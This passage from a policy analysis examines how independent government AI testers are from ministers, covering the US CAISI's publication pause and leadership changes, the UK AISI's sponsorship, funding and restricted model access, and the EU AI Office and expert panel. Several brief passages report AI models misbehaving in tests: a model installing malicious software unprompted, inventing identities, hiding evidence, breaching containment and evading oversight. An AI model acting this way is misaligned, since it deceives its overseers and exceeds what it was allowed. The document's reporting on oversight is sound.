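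On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the main points. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

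The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Mythos could help someone mount a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. These risks are a serious reason for caution, but the White House did not cite them on the record. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within three weeks. In a letter of 26 June, he asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of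 Science and Technology Policy, and sent Lutnick only a copy, so he evidently thought the decision lay with the White House. His letter does not independently confirm the instruction, because he was relying on the Journal's report.

### What stopped, and when

CAISI was publishing again within six weeks of the reported instruction. It finished assessing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, and NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. On 23 July NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute on Moonshot AI's newest model, which it updated on 12 August.

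According to the joint report, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so with an average of 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

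CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also included scores for American models. On the test that uses the browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, with some of Mythos's safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. Mythos was one of the models whose possible misuse had worried officials in June. If the instruction was meant to keep such information from the public, it had either lapsed by July or allowed exceptions.

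Several explanations fit these facts, and no public document shows which is right. The Journal had described a pause while the government implemented the order, and that pause may have ended. The instruction may have covered only reports on American models that companies had shared in confidence. Or officials may have approved only the reports in which Chinese models trailed. This last possibility is the most troubling, because the public would see American models only as the winners of a comparison and learn little about their dangers.

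The halt is also hard to see in the publication record, because CAISI had always published evaluations at long intervals. After its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the next evaluation of a named model on NIST's list is that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026. Without the Journal's report, the weeks between 9 June and 17 July would not have seemed unusual. Most of the 40 or more evaluations that CAISI had completed by May were unpublished even before the reported order to pause.

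Chinese propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan had specifically asked CAISI to study, no longer appear in its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, security and safeguards, and the Kimi K3 report covers only cyber abilities. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected to the omission in a letter to Lutnick of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The omission is puzzling, because a report on Chinese censorship would hardly have embarrassed the administration. A shortage of staff or time could explain it as well as an instruction to leave the subject out, particularly for the Kimi K3 report, which came out a week after the model did.

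By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). This cannot be true of the whole period since June, but it may well be true of the months after the Kimi K3 report. In late November the latest news item on the centre's main page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still the GLM-5.2 assessment, but the page is incomplete, since it also omitted the later Kimi K3 report. If there was a second, longer gap in publication, it began just after CAISI lost its director, and the vacancy may have contributed to it.

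### Chris Fall's resignation

On 20 July Commerce confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. Axios' *Scoop* quoted a Commerce official as saying that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who became director of NIST on 30 June, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks and would run CAISI in the meantime. In April, however, the department's spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership without mentioning a time limit. The early search for a successor fits either a temporary appointment or a decision to replace him.

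Khanna gave a third version in his letter. In his questions to Lutnick, he wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, and he asked for the justification. Yet earlier in the letter he said that Fall had resigned. There is much less evidence that Fall was forced out than that Burns was. SC Media noted that Fall resigned while the White House was stressing CAISI's importance.

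Khanna also asked about the deleted web page and the publication halt, and wanted answers by 1 September. Commerce had said in July that it expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks". In November the post was still vacant, and Raman was still doing the director's work alongside his main job.

### Closer to the White House

CAISI's formal place in government did not change. Its careers page, updated on 30 September, describes it as a research unit that reports directly to the director of NIST.

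On 12 October, however, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA carried a summary of the story. An unnamed White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him.

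The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. This may be a looser form of the October plan or a separate arrangement. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that coordinates federal AI policy.

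By early December that group had become the centre of activity. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported that it met AI companies to discuss a voluntary safety accord they had signed in September. The companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and wanted an independent committee to start meeting by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, had already asked what role government testing would play if the companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outside evaluators.

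Congress may yet obtain some of the missing documents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House.

### The money

The government does not appear to have used CAISI's budget to punish it. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, the same as in 2024/25. Transformer puts its total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because it is also receiving a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

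The centre still has too little money for the work it has to do. The British institute has several times its budget, and a third of the centre's money this year is borrowed and will run out. At the end of September, CAISI's careers page listed six teams, all marked as not hiring. Bills in Congress would raise the centre's budget and write its duties into law, where they are not currently defined.

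### Was CAISI captured?

The table applies the four questions from the test for ministerial capture to the main changes.

| Change | Who wanted it? | By what means? | Against which stated purpose? | What effect on output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name and mission, June 2025 | Trump and Lutnick, openly | Public announcement | It replaced the old purpose | Testing went on; the published evaluations dealt with Chinese models |
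| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | The White House, according to Transformer; Commerce, by its own account | Dismissal, or a change of mind during hiring | None that is clear | None known |
| Deletion of the web page, May 2026 | Unknown | Commerce removed it from its site | None that is clear | Less public information about the agreements |
| Halt to reports, June 2026 | Cairncross and other officials, according to unnamed sources | Unpublished instruction | Possibly the task of publishing on Chinese models | Uncertain; two reports appeared in July |
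| Resignation of Fall, July 2026 | Unknown | Resignation | None that is clear | Post vacant into November |
| Reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | The White House, reportedly at Lutnick's invitation | Informal request | The formal line to NIST's director | Not yet known |

Most of the reported pressure came from the White House, which bypassed the sponsoring ministry, but Commerce also played a part. Lutnick set the new mission, and his department took down the web page and said the decision about Burns was its own. If he invited two White House officials to manage the centre with him, he helped to weaken his department's control over it. That claim needs some caution, because a Commerce official had reason to present a loss of control as the secretary's choice. Commerce also had reason to defend the centre in the May dispute, since it stood to lose influence if the intelligence agencies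 took over the testing. A rule that protected CAISI only from the Commerce Secretary would probably have done little for it in 2026.

AI companies don't seem to have wanted the halt. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's report, and much of the industry reportedly favoured the centre because of its technical expertise. The centre's mission is also friendlier to industry than its original one. It includes protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is an odd duty for a neutral tester, though the government assigned it publicly.

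The evidence that the government sidelined CAISI is stronger than the evidence that anyone captured it. In mid-2026 Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical abilities, but the centre's results apparently had little influence on the decision. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found, but none that CAISI had found.

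The evidence falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Nobody has shown that an official altered a result or stopped a particular test. If the Journal's sources are right, the June instruction was interference. It covered a whole class of reports, so it was broader than a typical case direction, but officials gave it privately, as they would for a single report. The third question is the hardest to answer for CAISI. Under its mission, CAISI serves as a point of contact for companies but owes the public almost nothing. Only one of its tasks clearly mentions publication, and officials decide what is "appropriate". CAISI could therefore stop publishing without departing from its stated purpose, which makes capture very difficult to prove.

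### The case for closeness

If CAISI's main problem was that nobody listened to it, moving it closer to the White House might help. The Associated Press reports the argument that contact with Trump's circle could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Mythos gives this argument some support, because the president listened to the people who prevailed and not to CAISI's scientists. Britain offers a partial precedent, since the chief technology officer of its institute also advises the prime minister on AI. Several departments also have a legitimate stake in AI. Administration officials told reporters in August that sharing oversight among them was the right approach because the technology affects so many industries, according to KQ2.

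The argument would be stronger if the arrangement came with a budget, a permanent director and a public statement of who decides what. None of these had appeared by November. Moving three senior people out of a small unit that has no permanent head and is not hiring could leave it with less expertise, even if those three gained influence. Staff who report informally to the president's advisers also have no written instruction to cite when someone asks them to drop a finding. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, and neglecting risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. CAISI might then gain influence inside government while telling the public less. The White House could offer some reassurance by letting the centre resume its reports, including those on American models.

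## How independent is the British AI Security Institute?

AISI has had a much easier time than CAISI. It has more money, it publishes often, and nobody has reported an order to stop. But its legal protection is hardly better, and it has mostly worked under ministers who wanted its work, so it is hard to tell how it would behave under ministers who didn't.

### A directorate without a statute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 by making a four-month-old team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. Parliament passed no law to create it. AISI has described itself as a "directorate" of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), meaning an internal division, which in British practice has no legal existence of its own. The institute's staff are civil servants, and ministers can reorganise or close it without asking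 Parliament.

AISI also has no legal power to make developers give it access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let governments test models before release, but MPs found the following year that AISI had been unable to get access to some of them, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Access later improved a great deal, but developers still took part voluntarily, as Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in September 2026 (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

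British arm's-length bodies normally have a framework document, a published agreement with the sponsoring department on appointments, spending and what the minister may order. They also have an accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for their spending. A directorate within a department normally has neither, and the department's most senior civil servant answers for its spending. AISI's entry on the government website gives its mission and parent department but mentions no framework document or publication policy. AISI may well have internal rules on who approves a report, but outsiders cannot hold a minister to them without seeing them.

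Ministers seem to control the senior appointments. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the Taskforce, would chair the new body. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office, the prime minister and the AI minister jointly announced the appointment of a vice-chair to AISI, without saying how long the term would last. The director has changed at least once in 2026, and AISI now has two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The government has not announced that either director has more protection against dismissal than an ordinary civil servant.

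### The renaming as a test case

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. The release also stated that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the institute's launch in 2023, the government had asked it to explore "all the risks", including bias and misinformation. So either the work was going to change, or the institute had never done much on that part of its original remit.

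Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, and his letter shows that he sets the institute's remit. Kyle (2025) said he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He had also launched a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. Other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would now deal with bias. He promised to place the letter in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament.

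Kyle's direction was general and he gave it openly, so it raises little suspicion of capture. But it shows how easily a minister can rewrite AISI's purpose, since Kyle did not need Parliament's consent and informed it after the announcement.

Critics objected on two grounds. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, focused on AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine military uses of AI, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would pass systems before they were ready. Evaluation, she argued, "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She had some reason to worry about this, because the press release announcing AISI's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate team, the Sovereign AI unit, negotiated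 the agreement, but the same minister was responsible for that unit and AISI.

Others objected more to the removal of bias from the institute's remit. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quoted a sarcastic comment from The Register, a technology news site, that people could now enjoy racist AI as long as they kept it away from terrorism and sex crimes. The GovInsider article also reported complaints that "security" covers a narrower range of problems than "safety".

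AISI's later work suggests that the change was smaller than these critics feared. Its first grant fund under the new name, described in DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000. The fund covered misuse and the failure of critical systems, but also human oversight of AI systems that act on their own, a central concern of AI safety long before the renaming. By February 2026 AISI had chosen 60 projects for its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The Alignment Project had £27 million from AISI and its partners.

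Some work on social effects also continued. AISI ran large experiments, published in *Science*, on how chatbots persuade people. In 2026 it began a partnership with the voice-AI company ElevenLabs that covers the societal implications of artificial voices. AISI has not featured any work on bias since the change. Hogarth's claim that the institute had always concentrated on security therefore looks broadly fair, though any projects that staff stopped proposing would not appear in its published work.

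The institute's presentation changed more than its scientific work. DSIT told researchers that the grant fund would raise public confidence in AI, increase its adoption and so help the economy grow. If DSIT values the institute for building confidence in AI, the institute may find it harder to publish results that damage that confidence.

### The law that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, press reports indicated that DSIT wanted a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Those commitments included access for testing before release, so the bill could have given AISI both legal backing against the companies and more distance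 from its minister.

The government did some of the preparation for AI security regulation. Antony Declercq, AISI's former head of institutional strategy, led official work on designing the institutions for it, according to his RAND staff profile. But no bill had reached Parliament by December 2025. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article by a Labour contributor, attributes this to competing priorities.

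It still had not arrived a year later. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The accompanying plans were more modest. Ministers would consider using an existing cyber security bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but they did not propose compulsory testing.

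In November the Commons business committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models. It called for legislation in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI (Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

Companies may show more to a team that cannot punish them, which is an advantage of voluntary testing. But Araujo and colleagues saw the threat of tougher rules as one reason for companies to cooperate, and that threat weakens each time a government promises a law and does not introduce it.

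### A new sponsor in July 2026

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. At the end of November, the page on AISI's website carrying its letter to Burnham still described the institute as part of DSIT.

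The move put AISI closer to both the prime minister and people whose job is to promote AI. According to the same fact sheet, the Cabinet Office took charge of AI adoption in the civil service. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government would pursue the growth and prosperity that AI might bring. If AISI found a serious fault in a model that the government was about to adopt, it would embarrass its sponsor.

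Narayan's position creates a second conflict of interest. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that he attends cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new business department. Those two departments also share control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI firms such as Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, whose models AISI tests. Nobody has alleged that the fund influenced a test, but AISI needs stronger safeguards than it has because one minister has an interest in both the investments and the tests.

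Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake". Hogarth also criticised the reorganisation in public, warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Few heads of public bodies would publicly criticise a new prime minister's first decision, and Hogarth's remark is some of the best evidence that AISI's leaders do not feel intimidated. However, he was commenting on the administration of government, not on a test result.

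The reorganisation may also have complicated Parliament's scrutiny of AISI. In a letter to de Zoete of 7 September, the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The summer recess could account for part of the delay. The committee also scrutinises the business department, while AISI had just moved to the Cabinet Office, so officials may have been unsure who should reply.

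### Money

Four days before the autumn Budget, the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the sum on 28 October. Press accounts of the Budget do not specify how many years this money covers, so its effect on AISI's annual spending is unclear. The Budget also gave the Sovereign AI Unit an extra £140 million to back British AI companies, according to Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments*.

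AISI was already well funded. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026 published in The Indian Express, put its government backing at £360 million and its staff at roughly 100. The Associated Press estimated in November that CAISI's annual allocation was about one-eighth of AISI's budget (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

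Ministers have not punished AISI for reporting dangers, and its funding has grown along with its warnings. This pattern could tempt it to exaggerate, but there is little sign that it has. Several developers, which had no such incentive, disclosed alarming behaviour by their own models in 2026.

Ministers can still reverse all of this. A large budget makes AISI less dependent on any single company, but no law guarantees that budget, and a later government could cut it in one spending round.

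### Shared staff and friendly companies

In August 2025 the government appointed Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, as the prime minister's AI adviser. She would split her time between Downing Street and the institute and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Her new job included realising the economic benefits of AI.

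Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons, and became part-time vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Narayan thanked her for building up AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). So for a year, the person in charge of AISI's technical work was also helping to deliver the government's plans for AI growth.

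The arrangement had advantages, because a prime minister whose adviser runs the tests will hear about a dangerous result quickly and from someone who understands it. But the adviser will also know when a result would be inconvenient for the prime minister.

AISI also has close ties to the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in early 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to an encyclopedia article, *AI Security Institute*. Such a background helps with access to secrets, and nothing in AISI's record under Beaumont suggests it became more secretive. It published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, a broad account of two years of testing, while he was in charge.

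A newer link to the security services could matter more. MI5, the domestic security service, has set up a centre to assess AI threats, which will draw on expertise from AISI, the police and cyber agencies. Ken McCallum, MI5's head, said one purpose was to prevent different parts of government from issuing conflicting assessments, according to Sada El-Balad's *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. A shared assessment would spare ministers some confusion, but it could also make it harder for AISI to disagree in public.

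The government also seeks support from the companies that AISI tests. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new government biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is more than the £120 million the Budget added for AISI, although the credits cost the companies less than their face value. AISI itself has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In 2024, a House of Lords committee had already warned about this kind of closeness and recommended stronger governance in DSIT and the regulators to reduce the risk of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" (IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*).

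### Six weeks of restricted access

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told the chair of the business committee that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1.

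The reason became clearer three weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, was also reportedly among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing. A senior American official defended the request by pointing out that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

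The interruption was only partial, as AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, perhaps because American agencies had already finished with it. The White House's request may also not explain the missing Mythos model, since Anthropic has not publicly said that it does.

The British response showed how little AISI speaks independently of the government. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the missing model in the Commons, Burnham replied in general terms about AI's risks and benefits. A Cabinet Office spokesperson then defended AISI's record, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Later in September, an AISI spokesperson gave ITPro a statement with the same opening sentence as the one the British government gave Bloomberg. The AISI spokesperson called Britain a world leader in AI security and did not complain about the American request.

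On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Telegraph had reported the day before that Washington had reversed its request that AI developers not share models (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he said a recent summit with King Charles had helped the talks. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

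In July, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that American restrictions on some models showed the danger of relying on allies, who could cut off access "at the whim" of their governments.

A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would help only in part, because a company under pressure from the US government might release the model in Britain later. The dispute also gave AISI a new reason to depend on its ministers, because a minister had to use diplomacy to recover access that AISI had previously arranged with the companies. The British government has just persuaded the US government to relent, so it may be reluctant to let AISI publish something that offends the US government. There is no evidence that this has happened.

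### Has AISI published anything its ministers did not want?

AISI has published findings that companies would have preferred to keep quiet. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It has also disclosed trouble in its own tests, reporting in the summer of 2026 that Mythos had tried to install malicious software without being told to, had invented identities to win people's approval and had then tried to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*.

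That disclosure could have damaged AISI, since a reader might ask why the test had run for an hour. After similar incidents at several organisations, the technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre said that developers and users needed real-time oversight and that detection after the fact would not be enough. He did not name AISI, but his advice also applies to testers. An institute that cared mainly about its reputation would have been tempted to describe the episode more vaguely.

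The Trends Report of December 2025 is the closest AISI has come to publishing something unwelcome to ministers, because it appeared when the government was presenting AI chiefly as a source of growth. AISI reported that testers could get round the safeguards of every system they had tried. DSIT's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, included that finding, but in a sentence that ended by praising "huge strides", and then added that one kind of attack now took testers about 40 times longer to find. Both statements were accurate. The department used its control of the announcement to emphasise the better news, but did not suppress anything. It also stressed that the report was not meant to recommend policies, which spared ministers an awkward question about what they would do.

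Under Burnham, AISI's warnings have become useful to the government. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AISI had written to him about the growing risks, and quoted its view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. AISI also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham used the occasion to call for an international agreement on AI at the G20 summit that Britain will host in 2027.

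AISI published the letter the same day, under the names of its two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows that it did so at Burnham's request. A request about a single document is case direction, though an open request to publish is the least worrying form of it. The episode is good evidence that AISI has influence, which supports the argument for keeping testers close to the head of government, but it is much weaker evidence that AISI is independent. If the directors had written that the risks were exaggerated, Burnham would have had no reason to ask for publication, and the public might never have learned that the letter existed.

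No clear case has come to light in which AISI published a finding against its ministers' wishes, or in which ministers stopped it from publishing one. This may be because they have rarely disagreed. Most of AISI's adverse findings concern foreign companies' models, and British ministers can usually welcome those. A much better test of AISI's independence would be a serious fault in a model that the Cabinet Office was introducing across the civil service, or in a product from a company backed by the Sovereign AI Fund.

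## Do other governments keep their evaluators further from ministers?

The European Union does not keep its evaluators further from ministers, although it has given them legal powers that the British and American testers lack. Its AI Office is part of a department that also promotes European AI. Most other places are less clear, because published comparisons of government evaluators cover their funding and research topics in much more detail than their protection from ministers.

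The EU entries in the table rely mainly on the EU's own legal documents. Most of the others rely on 2024 comparisons by the Centre for Future Generations and Araujo and colleagues, so some may be out of date. "Not checked" marks a question whose answer may well be in a country's own documents. "Joint reports" means the institute took part in international tests with published results.

| | Host organisation | Sponsoring ministry | Legal basis | Funding period | Who appoints the head | Results published? |
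|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | The Commission's digital department | Commission decision of 2024; AI Act | Yearly allocation, after €46.5 million to set up | The Commission | Joint reports; opinions of its expert panel, with exceptions |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Economy ministry | Not checked | Unclear in 2024 | Not checked | Joint reports |
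| South Korea | A public research institute (unconfirmed) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Joint reports |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state agency | Not checked | S$50 million grant in 2022; later funding unclear | Not checked | Joint reports |
| Canada | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | C$50 million for 2024–29 | Not checked | Joint reports |
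| Australia | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Joint reports |
| India | Consulting on an institute in 2024; since then not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | No part in the joint tests |
| France | Two research and measurement bodies in 2024; later apparently a security secretariat | Not checked | Not checked | Unclear in 2024 | Not checked | Joint reports |

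Canada's five-year funding should make its institute less exposed than CAISI to yearly budget pressure, provided later governments honour it. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that India had only just announced public consultations in October 2024.

### The EU AI Office

During negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, the European Parliament wanted an independent EU body with its own legal personality (Holistic AI's *European Artificial Intelligence Office Established*). The Commission, the EU's executive, instead created the European AI Office through its own *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*. The decision made the office part of the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, and subject to that department's annual management plan.

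The decision tasks the office with both enforcing the AI Act and speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI that contributes to Europe's competitiveness. The department supplied the office's first officials from its existing staff. Operating money comes from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, which the decision counts among the EU's measures for encouraging the uptake of AI. A cut to that programme could therefore hurt both AI promotion and evaluation.

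The office's first head was Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997 who had been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry (Kroet (2024), in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*). Her duties as head included the AI Act and two programmes for building up and spreading AI in Europe, the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI strategy, according to IHI's *Lucilla SIOLI Bio*. The European Commission lists six units in the office. Two of them, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", are clearly about oversight, while most of the others deal with research, innovation or uses of AI. The conflict between promoting and testing AI therefore arises in the job of the official who runs the tests, one level lower than in Britain, where it arises in the minister's job.

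The EU's advantage is legal power. In August 2026 the office began overseeing compliance with the Act by developers of general-purpose models (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents, evaluate models, request changes and impose very large fines. In the autumn the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which they had lost control of models. It asked about every containment breach, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since (the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The companies could have declined to answer the same questions from AISI or CAISI.

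However, these powers belong to the Commission, and the office mostly prepares its decisions. Commissioners are politicians with trade and industrial policies to defend. They could delay a case against an American developer during trade talks without anyone altering a test result. But no single national government can give the office orders, a protection that national institutes lack.

Legal powers also do not guarantee expertise. The Centre for Future Generations pointed out that the office had neither a head of AI safety nor a chief scientist more than 100 days after its launch, while AISI had published its first progress report after 81 days. The Centre suggested that the office concentrate on regulation and leave risk assessment to a new, more scientific institution. The office has since recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI, although Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing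 the EU AI Office* describes continuing difficulties.

The Commission has also hired outside specialists, including METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, to help it spot signs that a model may be evading human oversight (The Irish Times (2026)). Such contractors are outside the department's chain of command but depend on it for contracts.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act also created a panel of independent experts, which comes closer to having the protection that the AI Office lacks. The Commission chose its 60 members after an open call and appointed them in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. At least four-fifths of the members must come from EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The members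 recommend a chair from among themselves, but the Commission appoints the chair.

Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Act also forbids them to take instructions from anyone, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. The regulation gives it no general right to remove someone whose advice it dislikes, but the Commission can decline to renew that person's term.

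The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. It can issue one if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The law presumes a model belongs there if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, test the model or place extra safety duties on its developer.

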